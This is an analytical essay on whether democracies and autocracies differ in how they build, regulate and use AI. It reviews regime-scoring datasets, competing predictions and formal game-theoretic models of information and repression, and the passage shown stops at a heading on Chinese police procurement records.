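# Does regime type shape how states build, govern and deploy frontier AI?

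## Regime type, frontier AI and the rival predictions

Regime type describes how a country picks its rulers and what constrains them in office. It ranges from closed autocracy, where no contested election decides who governs, to liberal democracy, where voters can remove a government and courts and legislatures can restrain it between elections. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, not single-purpose systems such as face recognition. Scholars disagree about whether and how regime type shapes the way states build, regulate and use AI. Some expect AI to strengthen autocracies because it makes a population easier to monitor and steer. Others expect it to mislead autocrats, who already struggle to get honest information. Still others attribute most of the variation between states to wealth, security budgets and administrative capacity.

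### How researchers score regimes

Much of the statistical work takes its regime scores from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that collects expert judgements on more than 600 attributes of political systems. Our World in Data's *The "Regimes of the World" data* explains the procedure. On average, 38 experts per country, about five per topic, answer narrow questions on subjects such as election fraud. They also rate hypothetical countries so that a statistical model can correct for differences in how strictly they grade. The model produces a best estimate with an upper and a lower bound.

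Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018), in *Regimes of the World (RoW)*, turned these scores into four classes. A democracy must score above 2 on 0–4 scales for both multiparty elections and free and fair elections, and above 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines 41 indicators covering areas such as clean elections and freedom of association. Half of that index is a weighted average of its components and half is their product, so one very low component lowers the whole score sharply. A liberal democracy must also give men and women access to justice, enforce its laws transparently, and score above 0.8 on an index of civil liberties and of judicial and legislative checks. RoW divides autocracies by whether the chief executive and the legislature face multiparty elections, even unfair ones.

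The main alternative is the Economist Intelligence Unit's (EIU) *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), which covers electoral process, functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. The index uses 60 indicators, according to Axios' *Global democracy score hits historic low* (2025), and EIU's own country analysts supply most of the ratings. Each country receives a score from 0 to 10, with class boundaries at 8, 6 and 4 (The Common Sense, *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*, 2026).

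*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey, counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025 (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). EIU (2026) counts 74 full or flawed democracies among 167 countries and territories for the same year.

| V-Dem class | Countries | EIU class | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 31 | Full democracy (above 8) | 26 |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | Flawed democracy (6 to 8) | 48 |
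| Electoral autocracy | 57 | Hybrid regime (4 to 6) | 32 |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | Authoritarian (below 4) | 61 |

The EIU and V-Dem categories do not match. EIU classifies Singapore and Thailand as flawed democracies, while V-Dem classifies them as electoral autocracies. V-Dem also has no class for hybrid regimes, a term that usually means states that hold elections but skew them or leave the executive weakly constrained. It counts most of these states as electoral autocracies and some as weaker electoral democracies. Borderline cases are common. Allowing for measurement error, Nord and colleagues estimate that the true number of democracies is between 74 and 95. Zambia once moved from autocracy to democracy in the data because its index score rose from 0.49 to just over the 0.5 threshold.

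These scores also partly reflect factors that studies of AI need to separate from regime type. V-Dem's measure of democracy includes freedom of expression, so a government that automates its censorship lowers its score, and some of the correlation between autocracy and repressive AI follows from the definitions alone. The "functioning of government" category in EIU's index includes the effectiveness of the civil service, which is close to state capacity, the explanation that sceptics offer as an alternative to regime type.

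The United States is a particular problem for older work because V-Dem moved it from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, after more than fifty years in the top class. V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in a single year. A study using V-Dem data that end in 2024 therefore treats the home of several leading AI laboratories as a liberal democracy, which V-Dem no longer does. EIU made a smaller change, cutting the country's score from 7.85 to 7.65, and still calls it a flawed democracy, as it has since 2016.

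### Building, governing and deploying

Claims that autocracies are "ahead" or "behind" in AI often conflate three questions: who builds frontier models, who regulates them and how, and who deploys AI on whom. A country's position on one does not reliably predict its position on the others. Building frontier models takes capital, chips and engineers, and democracies differ in how they do it. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) contrasts largely private development in the United States with a state-led model in China and a mix of investment and regulation in Europe.

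Deploying AI requires much less than building it, since a state doesn't need a frontier laboratory to watch its citizens. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes surveillance packages that governments can buy ready to use. The interested governments include Myanmar's military junta, but also those of Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia.

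It also matters whom a state uses AI on. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) describes Israeli monitoring of Palestinians' calls, posts and travel in the West Bank as a working prototype of total surveillance. V-Dem classifies Israel as an electoral democracy and scores the West Bank separately, as an electoral autocracy. A dataset that includes only the operator's regime type would record this as surveillance by a democracy, which is correct but omits that the Palestinians being monitored cannot vote that government out.

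Most of the statistical evidence concerns deployment, and nearly all of that concerns face recognition that governments, especially Chinese police forces, bought before 2020. Researchers studied these purchases because the contracts left records they could count by place and date. Frontier models differ from face recognition in their data, economics and uses. A face-recognition system matches an image to a database, so its accuracy depends on photographs, which a police state has in plenty and which self-censorship does not distort. A frontier model learns mostly from text, which censorship and fear do distort. Many firms could sell a decent face-recognition product in 2018, but only a few can pay for the computing power that a frontier model needs. A camera network can establish who stood in a square, whereas a language model can sort through what millions of people wrote and summarise it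 for an official.

Studies of cameras can still reveal something about demand, such as whether officials seek AI when they feel threatened. But they cannot establish whether an autocracy can train a competitive general-purpose model, or whether such a model would give its rulers accurate answers on politically sensitive subjects.

### Three predictions

**Autocracies gain.** Harari treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them. With twentieth-century technology, concentration was inefficient because nobody at the centre could take in enough information fast enough, which Harari considers one reason the Soviet economy fell behind the American one. He argues that AI removes this limit because it can process enormous amounts of data centrally. Machine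 learning also improves with more data, so a state that pools everything about a billion people should end up with better algorithms than one that protects privacy and holds partial records on a million. His example is a government that gains a large advantage in genetics by ordering all its citizens to hand over their DNA and medical records.

Harari also discusses control. He imagines North Koreans wearing bracelets that register anger when they look at a picture of the leader, but thinks such methods may often prove unnecessary, because a government that can easily manipulate feelings could leave elections in place. That is close to informational autocracy, rule that rests mainly on convincing the public that the leader is competent. Harari writes that AI "may" give dictatorships the advantage in efficiency, and that it "will almost certainly" allow the already powerful to consolidate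 their power. The essay's weakest step is the inference that more data leads to better decisions, which I think is important for everything that follows.

 More genomes do make for better genetics. More reports from frightened officials need not make for better policy.

**Autocracies mislead themselves.** In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI worsens the dictator's dilemma, in which repression protects a ruler but also hides discontent, so he does not know when he is in danger. They say AI feeds a regime's own ideology back to it in place of an accurate picture of the country. Farrell restates the case in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023), arguing that officials massage numbers that affect their careers and that a model trained on those numbers reproduces the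 distortion.

Democracies also have biased data, but they are supposed to be better at correcting the errors it causes. People harmed by a faulty system in an open society can complain, sue or go to the press. Under authoritarian rule those channels are weak or missing. In a passage that The Living Library reprints from his earlier post, *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine*, Farrell describes bias leading to error and error to further bias, with no ready way out. He offered this only as a plausible conjecture. A misled autocrat is also not necessarily a weak one, and the subtitle of the 2022 essay warns that AI makes dictators more dangerous.

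In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian raise a related doubt without assuming dishonest data. Any system that flags risky people needs a threshold. A low threshold flags innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents, and better engineering does not remove this tradeoff.

**Regime type matters little.** On this view, rich states with large security budgets and competent administrations buy and use AI, whatever their constitution. Its proponents usually cite Steven Feldstein's 2019 index of AI surveillance, which found many liberal democracies among the users. Carrozza and colleagues partly agree. They argue that AI's political effects depend on institutional capacity, the strength of civil society and how AI is adopted, and that AI does not simply weaken democracies and favour authoritarian states. But they still think regime type matters,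 and suspect that AI helps hybrid and autocratizing governments most. China built its surveillance apparatus over decades on top of neighbourhood committees and local police, and governments without that foundation can now buy AI to build up their capacity faster. If they are right, a study that tests only for a linear relation between democracy scores and AI could find none, and miss a stronger effect among regimes with middling scores.

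| Prediction | What one should observe if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracies gain | Protest falls where governments install AI. Autocracies build better systems wherever pooled state data matters. Their rules restrain companies but leave the state's own access to data alone. | Protest carries on as before. Democracies keep their lead even where autocracies hold more data. |
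| Autocracies mislead themselves | Models trained on censored text miss dissent. Official figures drift from independent measurements, and automation fails to close the gap. Errors last longer than in democracies with the same tools. | Automated collection bypasses officials and brings reported figures closer to the truth. |
| Regime type matters little | States with similar incomes, security budgets and administrations buy similar systems and put them to similar uses. | Equally rich and capable states with different regimes differ persistently in what they buy or whom they watch. |

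Heavy purchasing fits the predictions of Harari and of Farrell and colleagues equally well, because a ruler may buy cameras either because they work or because he believes the vendor. The two accounts predict different results, though both could be right in different domains. For example, a state might recognise every face in a crowd but misjudge why the people came.

The effects of digital surveillance are hard to judge from raw trends. Carrozza and colleagues note that the China Dissent Monitor's protest counts kept rising as surveillance deepened. This is at odds with the idea of total control, but it does not show that surveillance failed, because protest might have risen faster without it, as they acknowledge.

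### How researchers look for cause and effect

Studies of surveillance can never directly observe what would have happened without it. Comparing cities with many cameras to cities with few does not solve this problem. Restless cities probably buy more cameras, so a naive comparison would suggest that cameras cause protest.

One remedy is to compare each place with itself over time. In its standard form the researcher estimates

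$$y_{it} = a_i + b_t + \beta x_{it} + e_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is, say, the number of protests in city $i$ in year $t$ and $x_{it}$ is the number of cameras. The term $a_i$ absorbs everything about a city that stays constant, such as its geography or its history of unrest, and $b_t$ absorbs shocks that hit all cities in the same year. What remains, $\beta$, is the association between changes in cameras and changes in protest, and $e_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. A new police chief who buys cameras and also doubles the patrols would still spoil the estimate. The design has another limit that matters a good deal for this subject. All cities in mainland China live under the same national regime, so a comparison among them can show how one autocracy uses AI but not whether a democracy would have acted differently. Across countries, regime type changes too seldom in a short period to give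 the method much to work with.

Difference-in-differences applies the same idea to changes over time. Suppose protests in a city that installs cameras fall from 20 a year to 14, while in a similar city without them they fall from 18 to 16. The first city's drop is 6, but 2 of those would probably have come anyway, which leaves an estimated effect of 4 fewer protests. This assumes that protests would have fallen by the same number in both cities without the cameras. Researchers check whether the two cities followed parallel trends in earlier years, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. If the cameras lead protesters to travel to the second city, the estimate exaggerates the effect.

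Instrumental variables help when cause and effect run both ways, as with unrest and police spending. The researcher looks for something that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Rain is a common choice because it keeps people off the streets and police chiefs do not usually consider the weather when setting technology budgets. If rainy periods bring 10 fewer protests and 2 fewer camera contracts afterwards, the implied effect is 0.2 contracts per protest. This estimate would be wrong if rain also affected purchases directly, for example by damaging cameras or reducing a farming district's tax revenue. No statistical test can rule this out completely, so the reader has to judge whether the assumption is plausible. Even a sound instrument captures only the effect of protests that the weather could stop, and police may respond differently to people angry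 enough to march in heavy rain.

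## Formal models of information and repression

Whether AI helps an autocrat depends on what he already knows, what his subjects know and what each side can hide from the other. A formal model makes these assumptions explicit by specifying who observes what, who moves first and what each side loses by acting. Most of the relevant models don't include AI, and none is evidence about an actual country. They are useful because they show how AI would have to change what each side knows, or what it loses by acting, to make a ruler safer.

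### Buying a reputation

Ronald Wintrobe pioneered this work in 1990 with a model of a ruler who divides his resources between repressing citizens and buying their support. His "tinpot" dictators want only enough power to keep consuming, while his "totalitarians" want as much power as they can get. In Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive* (2015), the ruler instead stays in office as long as the public thinks he is competent, which makes their model the formal version of informational autocracy.

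In their model the ruler is either competent or incompetent. He and a small informed elite know which, but ordinary citizens have to infer it from their living standards, state propaganda and the elite's reports in independent media. Living standards depend on taxes and on the economy, which depends on both luck and the ruler's competence, so one bad year doesn't prove that he is incompetent. If enough citizens conclude that he is, they overthrow him. The elite also wants to remove an incompetent ruler but cannot do so without the masses.

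The ruler can spend money on four things: more convincing propaganda, censorship of independent media, bribes or threats that keep the elite quiet (co-optation), and police to put down a revolt. He pays for all of them out of taxes. Higher taxes make citizens poorer, and poorer citizens think less of him, which partly offsets what he gains from the spending.

Censorship and co-optation are substitutes because either one keeps the elite's bad news from reaching the public. Both complement propaganda, because a ruler's claim to be competent is more convincing when nobody contradicts it. Police repression is a substitute for all three, because a ruler who can crush any uprising has less reason to care what people believe.

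In Guriev and Treisman's model, citizens listen to propaganda despite the ruler's obvious motive to lie because a convincing performance is weak evidence of competence. A competent ruler can show his competence for free, while an incompetent one has to pay to fake the evidence and sometimes spends the money elsewhere. An incompetent ruler who survives for several years can even build up a good reputation, although citizens reason correctly from what they see.

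Guriev and Treisman's model has one equilibrium in which the ruler co-opts the elite by buying its support and another in which he censors it. Both can exist under the same conditions, because members of the elite have to coordinate on a response, and where both exist the ruler is safer with co-optation. Guriev and Treisman use this to explain why Morocco's monarchy prefers patronage and leaves the internet fairly open, while Iran filters it heavily. They also expect hard economic times to push rulers towards censorship. In Turkey, growth fell from 7.8 percent in 2010 to 0.8 percent in 2012, and the number of jailed journalists rose from 4 to 49. Rulers in the model use force against the general public only after other methods have failed, so citizens can infer from a crackdown that the ruler has run out of better options.

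The supporting evidence is mostly descriptive. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman 2019) uses data on leaders who took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Among those who took office in the 1980s, 62 percent averaged more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 percent for the 1970s cohort to 16 percent for the 2000s cohort. Human rights monitoring improved over the same decades, which should have raised the later counts, so the real decline may be steeper.

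They also counted words related to violence in leaders' speeches. These made up 1.41 percent of the words for overt dictators, 0.51 percent for informational autocrats and 0.65 percent for democrats. The samples are tiny, with seven, five and six leaders respectively. The overt dictators include Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini, so some of the contrast could come from the period rather than the type of rule.

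The closest test of the mechanism uses the Gallup World Poll for 2006–2017. If rulers deceive the public but not the elite, graduates in censored countries should rate their media as less free than other citizens do. They do, and the gap grows as press freedom falls, from zero where the press is free to a maximum of almost 8 percentage points. Graduates in autocracies also approve less of their leaders, even though they are more satisfied with their own lives. This fits the theory well, but less educated respondents may instead be more afraid to criticise the government to an interviewer. Such preference falsification would produce the same gap even if no one had been deceived.

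AI could lower the cost of three of the ruler's four tools. Software can read and filter posts that censors once read by hand, write propaganda in any quantity and help police find organisers. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, says in a conversation on Truex's *will ai create permanent dictatorships* that governments can automate the work of going through the information they collect. Carrozza and colleagues likewise say that AI adds speed, scale and an ability to adjust methods of control through constant feedback. AI does little to lower the cost of the fourth tool, co-optation, because a bribe costs whatever the recipient will accept, though it could perhaps show the ruler whom he needs to bribe.

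Some of these tools substitute for each other, so lower prices do not necessarily lead a ruler to use more of each. In the model, cheaper censorship leads to less bribery of the elite and more propaganda, while cheaper policing reduces the need for all the other tools. In Xu Xu's theory of digital surveillance, rulers who can identify their opponents similarly shift from broad co-optation to targeted repression. Which effect dominates depends on which price falls most, and nobody seems to have measured that.

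AI may also weaken the link between repression and a bad reputation. In the 2015 model, repression means using police against a crowd, which everyone can see. But Guriev and Treisman note in their 2019 article that surveillance technology has made it easier to identify troublemakers before they act, and that authorities in Russia and Morocco use short preventive detentions to disrupt opposition events. An arrest that few people hear about does not reveal incompetence to the public as a massacre does.

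The published version of the theory, Guriev and Treisman's *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020), ties the type of regime to the size of the informed elite. Overt dictatorship prevails where the elite is small, informational autocracy where it is larger, and democracy where it is too large to bribe or censor. If AI makes censorship cheaper, a ruler could silence a larger elite, and informational autocracy could survive at levels of education that would once have ended it. But AI could also weaken informational autocracy by enlarging the informed elite, since ordinary people could ask a capable model whether the official inflation figure is plausible, at least if the state does not control the model's answers.

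### When praise stops being informative

Guriev and Treisman model a ruler who manipulates a public that lacks information, whereas Wintrobe's 1998 work, which named the dictator's dilemma, concerns a ruler who lacks information himself. Wintrobe concluded that the more subjects fear a ruler, the less secure he is. The standard illustration is the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu, who in December 1989 addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in a Bucharest square. A crowd there had cheered him in 1968, but this one jeered. Video shows his shock, and he was dead four days later.

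Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, accept Wintrobe's premise that fear hides discontent but question whether his conclusion follows, because a repressive apparatus also lets the ruler stop a revolt early. They built a game between a ruler and an opposition to find out which effect is stronger.

The ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither player knows which. Both start with the same estimate, $p$, of the chance that he is popular. Then the public gives a signal, such as the reception of a speech. A popular ruler always receives praise. An unpopular one still receives it with probability $q$, because some people are too frightened to do otherwise, and $q$ rises with repression. By Bayes' rule, the belief that a praised ruler really is popular is

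$$\tilde p = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)q}$$

The numerator is the chance of sincere praise and the denominator is the chance of any praise. Praise proves popularity if $q$ is zero, but it becomes uninformative as $q$ approaches one, and the belief approaches $p$.

Next the ruler decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Staying in power is worth 1 to him. Mobilising guarantees survival but costs something, and what remains is the net payoff $\pi$. Repression raises $\pi$ as well as $q$, since a state with a large secret police can act at short notice and at less expense. The opposition sees what he has done and decides whether to challenge him, at a cost of $k$. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised. So the opposition challenges an unmobilised ruler if

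$$1 - \tilde p > k$$

and a ruler who expects that challenge mobilises if $\pi > \tilde p$, because $\tilde p$ is his chance of surviving without mobilising.

For $p = 0.4$ and $k = 0.3$, the table shows what happens after the public has praised the ruler. The last column instead gives his overall chance of losing power, calculated before anyone knows whether the public will praise him.

| Repression | $q$ | $\pi$ | Belief that he is popular | Outcome after praise | Overall chance of losing power |
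|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.87 | No challenge, no need to mobilise | 0% |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.57 | He gambles and the opposition challenges | 30% |
| Severe | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.43 | He mobilises and no challenge follows | 0% |

Under mild repression, the opposition sees a 0.13 probability that the ruler is unpopular. This is below its 0.3 cost of attacking, so it does not attack. The dilemma starts when $q$ passes about 0.29, where that probability reaches 0.3. Under moderate repression the probability is 0.43, and the opposition attacks. Mobilising would give the ruler a payoff of 0.4, but he has a 0.57 chance of surviving without it, so he takes the risk of not mobilising, which is the position Ceaușescu was in. Under severe repression the ruler no longer believes the praise, but the cost of mobilising is now so low that this hardly matters.

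If the public withholds its praise, the ruler faces no dilemma at any level of repression. Everyone knows he is unpopular, so he mobilises and survives. But mobilising lowers his payoff by 0.9, and open discontent is common under mild repression, so mild repression is worse for him than the table suggests. Averaged over all cases, his net payoff is 0.51 under mild repression, 0.52 under moderate and 0.80 under severe, so with these numbers a ruler free to choose would pick severe repression.

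So Wintrobe's conclusion holds only over a middle range of repression. A very repressive ruler does know less, but his ignorance leads him to mobilise against threats that may not exist. In the example he mobilises every time, including the 40 percent of cases in which he is popular. Evidence that censorship leaves a regime poorly informed therefore does not by itself show that the regime is in danger.

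### Elections and private intelligence

Under moderate repression, the opposition doesn't believe public displays of support for the ruler. An election he could lose is more convincing. In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, the ruler designs the election by choosing, for example, which opposition candidates may run and where observers may go. Under the design that serves him best, he always wins if he is popular. If he is unpopular, he wins by fraud as often as he can while ensuring that a victory still persuades the opposition to stay at home.

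With $q = 0.5$, that means stealing the election in about 57 percent of the cases in which he is praised but unpopular. After a victory, the belief that he is popular rises from 0.57 to 0.7, the level at which a challenge stops being worthwhile. His chance of survival after praise rises from 0.57 to 0.82, and his overall chance of losing power falls from 30 to about 13 percent. But he falls from power if he loses the vote, as Augusto Pinochet did in Chile after a plebiscite. More repression also forces him to make elections more honest, because praise alone is less credible. In the severe case he is still better off mobilising, which may be why the harshest autocracies seldom hold competitive votes.

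In the model, elections can make a regime more repressive. If building a security apparatus is moderately hard, a ruler without elections represses as much as he can while the opposition still believes public displays of support. Elections let him repress more. If building the apparatus is easy, elections instead let him repress less than he otherwise would. The abstract of the published article, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), mentions only the first result. The effect of elections matters for hybrid regimes, where Carrozza and colleagues suspect that AI helps governments most.

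An online appendix to the article gives the ruler a signal of his popularity that the opposition cannot see. This is the model's closest analogue to AI surveillance. *Calibrating the dictator's dilemma* (2026), an AI-written replication, re-derived the algebra and found it correct. It reports that a separate parameter sets how informative the signal is. The results match those of the basic model when the signal is uninformative, but when it is informative, the players randomise within a certain range of repressiveness.

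A simplified example, with numbers that do not come from the appendix, shows why. Suppose the ruler under moderate repression has a system that never sounds an alarm when he is popular and sounds one 80 percent of the time when he is not. If he mobilised after every alarm, the opposition could treat inaction as evidence of his popularity. The chance that a praised, unmobilised ruler was popular would rise to 0.87, and nobody would challenge him. But then a ruler who had just received an alarm would do better to ignore it and appear popular. The opposition anticipates this, so in equilibrium he ignores a little under half of the alarms and the opposition challenges an unmobilised ruler 60 percent of the time. His overall chance of losing power falls from 30 to about 10 percent.

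Good surveillance therefore helps this ruler a great deal, but it does not make him safe, because his opponents draw conclusions from his behavior. The example also assumes that repression does not affect the quality of his intelligence, which is doubtful for AI trained on what people say. A paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), argues that repression removes useful information from the training data, which is the authoritarian data problem.

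Another criticism in the replication is that the main model uses a single number, repressiveness, to determine both $q$ and $\pi$. This is a serious limitation for applying the model to AI, since the two can move separately. Suppose that face recognition helps police find organisers and raises $\pi$ from 0.4 to 0.6 under moderate repression, while $q$ stays at 0.5. Mobilising is now worth more than the 0.57 chance of surviving without it, so the ruler mobilises and keeps power. If a mildly repressive ruler instead puts up cameras that only frighten people into praising him, $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while $\pi$ stays at 0.1, and his chance of losing power rises from zero to 30 percent.

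Anastasopoulos and Lian describe something close to this second case as the "panopticon bluff". Governments and vendors exaggerate how much AI can monitor, and citizens censor themselves well beyond the state's real capacity to watch them, so the government gains compliance but loses information. If the model is roughly right, the effect of a surveillance system depends on whether it improves the state's ability to act and learn by more than it increases fear. No one has estimated $q$ or $\pi$ for a real country, and it is hard to see how anyone would, because $q$ is the frequency of insincere praise.

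### Loyal advisers and bad advice

Even a ruler with good data depends on someone to interpret it. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model a ruler who chooses how competent his chief adviser should be. The ruler is vulnerable in some periods but not in others. If he knew he was vulnerable, he would choose a safe policy that requires a sacrifice. Otherwise, he would choose a risky policy that requires none. He falls only if he is vulnerable and chooses the risky policy.

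The adviser receives a signal about the danger that is right with probability $c$, his competence. He can report it honestly or tell a vulnerable ruler that all is well. If he is honest and the ruler survives, he earns a wage $w$. If he lies and the ruler survives anyway, he suffers a punishment $f$. If he lies and the ruler falls, the new government gives him a reward, whose size depends on how close he is to the opposition. Writing $v$ for the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, an adviser who has seen signs of danger lies if the reward exceeds

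$$R^* = w + \frac{(1-v)(1-c)}{vc}\,(w+f)$$

The fraction shrinks as competence grows, so a more competent adviser will betray the ruler for a smaller reward. Suppose that $v$ is one half and that the wage and the punishment are both 1. An adviser who is right 60 percent of the time demands a reward of more than 2.3 before he lies, while one who is right 90 percent of the time demands only 1.2. The more competent adviser is almost certain that the ruler is in danger, and therefore that his lie will work and nobody will be left to punish him. The less competent adviser isn't sure enough to take the risk for so small a reward. In this model, less competent advisers are more loyal, without assuming that able people are less loyal by nature.

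The ruler trades competence against loyalty according to what he stands to lose. If he could retire after a defeat, or even return to office, he can risk appointing a competent adviser. Egorov and Sonin point out that 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held the post more than once. If he would be executed, he wants a loyal adviser. Repression raises the stakes. A ruler who eliminates his rivals is less likely to face a challenge in the next period, but he acquires a reputation for it, and whoever defeats him will not dare to let him live. He therefore appoints a less competent adviser, whose worse advice makes a fatal mistake more likely. There is always an equilibrium in which every winner represses, because a ruler who expects to be killed if he loses has no reason to spare his rivals. Under some conditions there is also an equilibrium without repression, in which rulers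 appoint more competent advisers. A ruler who appoints two advisers can choose more competent ones, since each doubts that the other will join a betrayal, but higher stakes still lower the competence he wants.

One of their results applies directly to AI, though they do not discuss AI. In every equilibrium with repression, more effective repression leads to less competent advisers. A tool that reliably keeps challengers away makes power more valuable and so makes losing it worse. Such a tool also narrows the conditions under which rulers can refrain from repression. If AI makes repression more effective, then under the model rulers will get worse advice.

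Using an AI adviser would not necessarily free a ruler from this trade-off. Software has no prospects under the next government and nothing to gain from lying, but the people who choose its data, maintain it and summarise its output do have such prospects, so the trade-off would apply to them. How much of it would remain depends on how far the ruler can do without these people, which cannot be determined from the model.

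The theory is at best a suggestive explanation of the war in Ukraine. Egorov and Sonin circulated a first version in April 2023, more than a year after the invasion, so they built it to fit an outcome they knew. Their other examples, including Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Argentina's invasion of the Falklands, are also disasters picked in hindsight. They concede that these disasters happened because inner circles failed to warn the ruler, whereas in the formal model the inner circle deliberately betrays the ruler. They also mention the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States, a democracy, launched after badly underestimating the cost. They distinguish this case because it did not endanger the American political order.

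### The calibration dilemma

*AI-tocracy dynamics* (Gomes 2026), the first of these models to include AI in the ruler's economy, leaves the central question open. It simulates an autocracy that invests in digital surveillance. If surveillance is effective, a deeply autocratic state can coexist in the long run with rapid progress in AI, and it prospers. If the government cannot extract useful data from social and economic life, deeper autocracy comes with declining AI technology, lower output and lower welfare. The model thus produces both of the main predictions about autocracy and AI as special cases, and which one holds depends on how effective surveillance is, which Gomes takes as given. The results are also numerical, so they show what can happen at chosen parameter values, not what usually happens.

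Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that for one important task, finding unknown dissidents in a whole population, surveillance cannot work well. The reason is that active dissidents are rare. Suppose a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is 99 percent accurate in the sense that it flags 99 percent of threats and clears 99 percent of everyone else. It will catch about ten of the ten. It will also flag 1 percent of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 innocent people. In general, if $b$ is the share of real threats, $s$ the share of them that the system catches and $e$ the share of innocents it flags by mistake, the chance that a flagged person is a real threat is

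$$r = \frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)e}$$

In this example, about one in a thousand flagged people would be a real threat. If threats were ten times as common, the share would still be only about one in a hundred. Accuracy alone is not very informative when threats are this rare, because a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.999 percent of the population.

Raising the alarm threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more opponents, which is the calibration dilemma. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people who learn which words or routes attract attention change them, so a model trained on last month's behaviour goes out of date. They interpret China's abrupt retreat from pandemic controls, such as its health codes, as a regime swinging between the two errors. They accept that AI works much better when police already have a suspect and a photograph, because the system then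 only has to confirm an identity.

Their claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic is also too strong. Any given system has to trade one error against the other, but a better system can reduce both. If $e$ fell from 1 percent to 0.001 percent, the scan would flag about ten innocent people instead of 10,000. Whether any system can predict dissent that well is an empirical question. The base rate alone is no reason to doubt it, but their points about evasion and bad data are.

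Police can also retest the people flagged by the first scan before arresting anyone, as doctors do when they screen for rare diseases. A second 99 percent test whose errors are independent of the first would leave about 100 innocent people flagged, along with 9.8 of the ten threats on average. A third such test would leave about one innocent person and 9.7 threats. But if the second test reads the same messages as the first, the errors won't be independent, and an innocent person whose jokes looked seditious once will look seditious again. Retesting also can't catch an opponent who has learned to pass the first test.

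Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that alerts pile up waiting for human review. The size of the backlog depends on how often the system runs. At an hour per case, 10,000 alarms would occupy about six officers for a year. If 10,000 new alarms came in every day, reviewing them would take 1,250 officers on eight-hour shifts for each million inhabitants. That is expensive, but some states have paid for it. In Xinjiang, where the authorities assign risk scores to Uyghurs, tens of thousands of security officers carry out the predictive policing, according to Steven Feldstein's account for the Human Rights Foundation. Language models that can read a flagged person's file would reduce the cost of review, although they might repeat the mistakes of the system that flagged the person.

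Another objection to the dilemma is that some rulers don't mind false alarms. Let $L$ be what it costs the regime to miss a real threat and $F$ what it costs to act against an innocent person. Acting on an alarm pays if

$$r > \frac{F}{F+L}$$

With $r$ at one in a thousand, that holds whenever missing an opponent is more than about a thousand times as bad for the ruler as punishing a bystander. A ruler who fears for his life and faces no courts may well weigh the two errors that way. Gehlbach and colleagues cite a 2011 study of Stalin's archives by Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, whose title includes the phrase "rational dictators and the killing of innocents".

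Anastasopoulos and Lian think $F$ is higher than such rulers suppose, because false alarms create grievances and teach people that obedience doesn't protect them. The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because in their own example an obedient citizen has a 1 percent risk of being flagged and a dissident has a 99 percent risk. Obedience protects people less if the scan is repeated. With an independent 1 percent risk every month, about 11 percent of innocent people would be flagged at least once within a year.

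Repression can provoke a backlash, but often does not. Guriev and Treisman's 2019 article reports a study of 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which governments killed more than 25 people while suppressing unarmed protest. The violence spurred further mobilisation at home in 30 percent of the cases and defections from the security forces in 17 percent. It backfired more often in richer countries and in those with opposition media. The comparison is loose because these cases were massacres, not mistaken police visits. In Iran, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, AI cameras failed to make women comply with the hijab law and could not prevent the mass protests of January 2026. The government survived by killing perhaps more than thirty thousand people.

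The dilemma should therefore be worst for informational autocrats, because their position depends on looking competent and thousands of visible mistakes would undermine it. It matters less to a regime that rules by fear, although mass false alarms will make its citizens' praise even less informative. Democracies face the same base rates when they screen travellers or bank transfers for terrorists, but their $F$ is higher because courts and the press make each mistake more damaging to the government. A democracy with working courts should then demand stronger evidence before it acts on an alarm, and will miss more real threats as a result. That restraint is weaker when the people being screened cannot vote or sue, as with foreigners abroad.

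## Chinese procurement records: unrest, police purchases and innovation

Testing whether rulers buy AI when they feel threatened, and whether it then reduces protest, requires data as well as models. The most detailed evidence comes from China, where government offices post tenders and contract awards online. These procurement records show what an office bought, when and from whom. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses them to test whether autocracy and AI strengthen each other. The paper claims that local unrest leads the police to buy face recognition, that these purchases reduce later unrest, and that the contracts make the winning companies more innovative. If all three claims are true, rulers who buy AI to protect themselves also fund further AI innovation.

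### What the study counted

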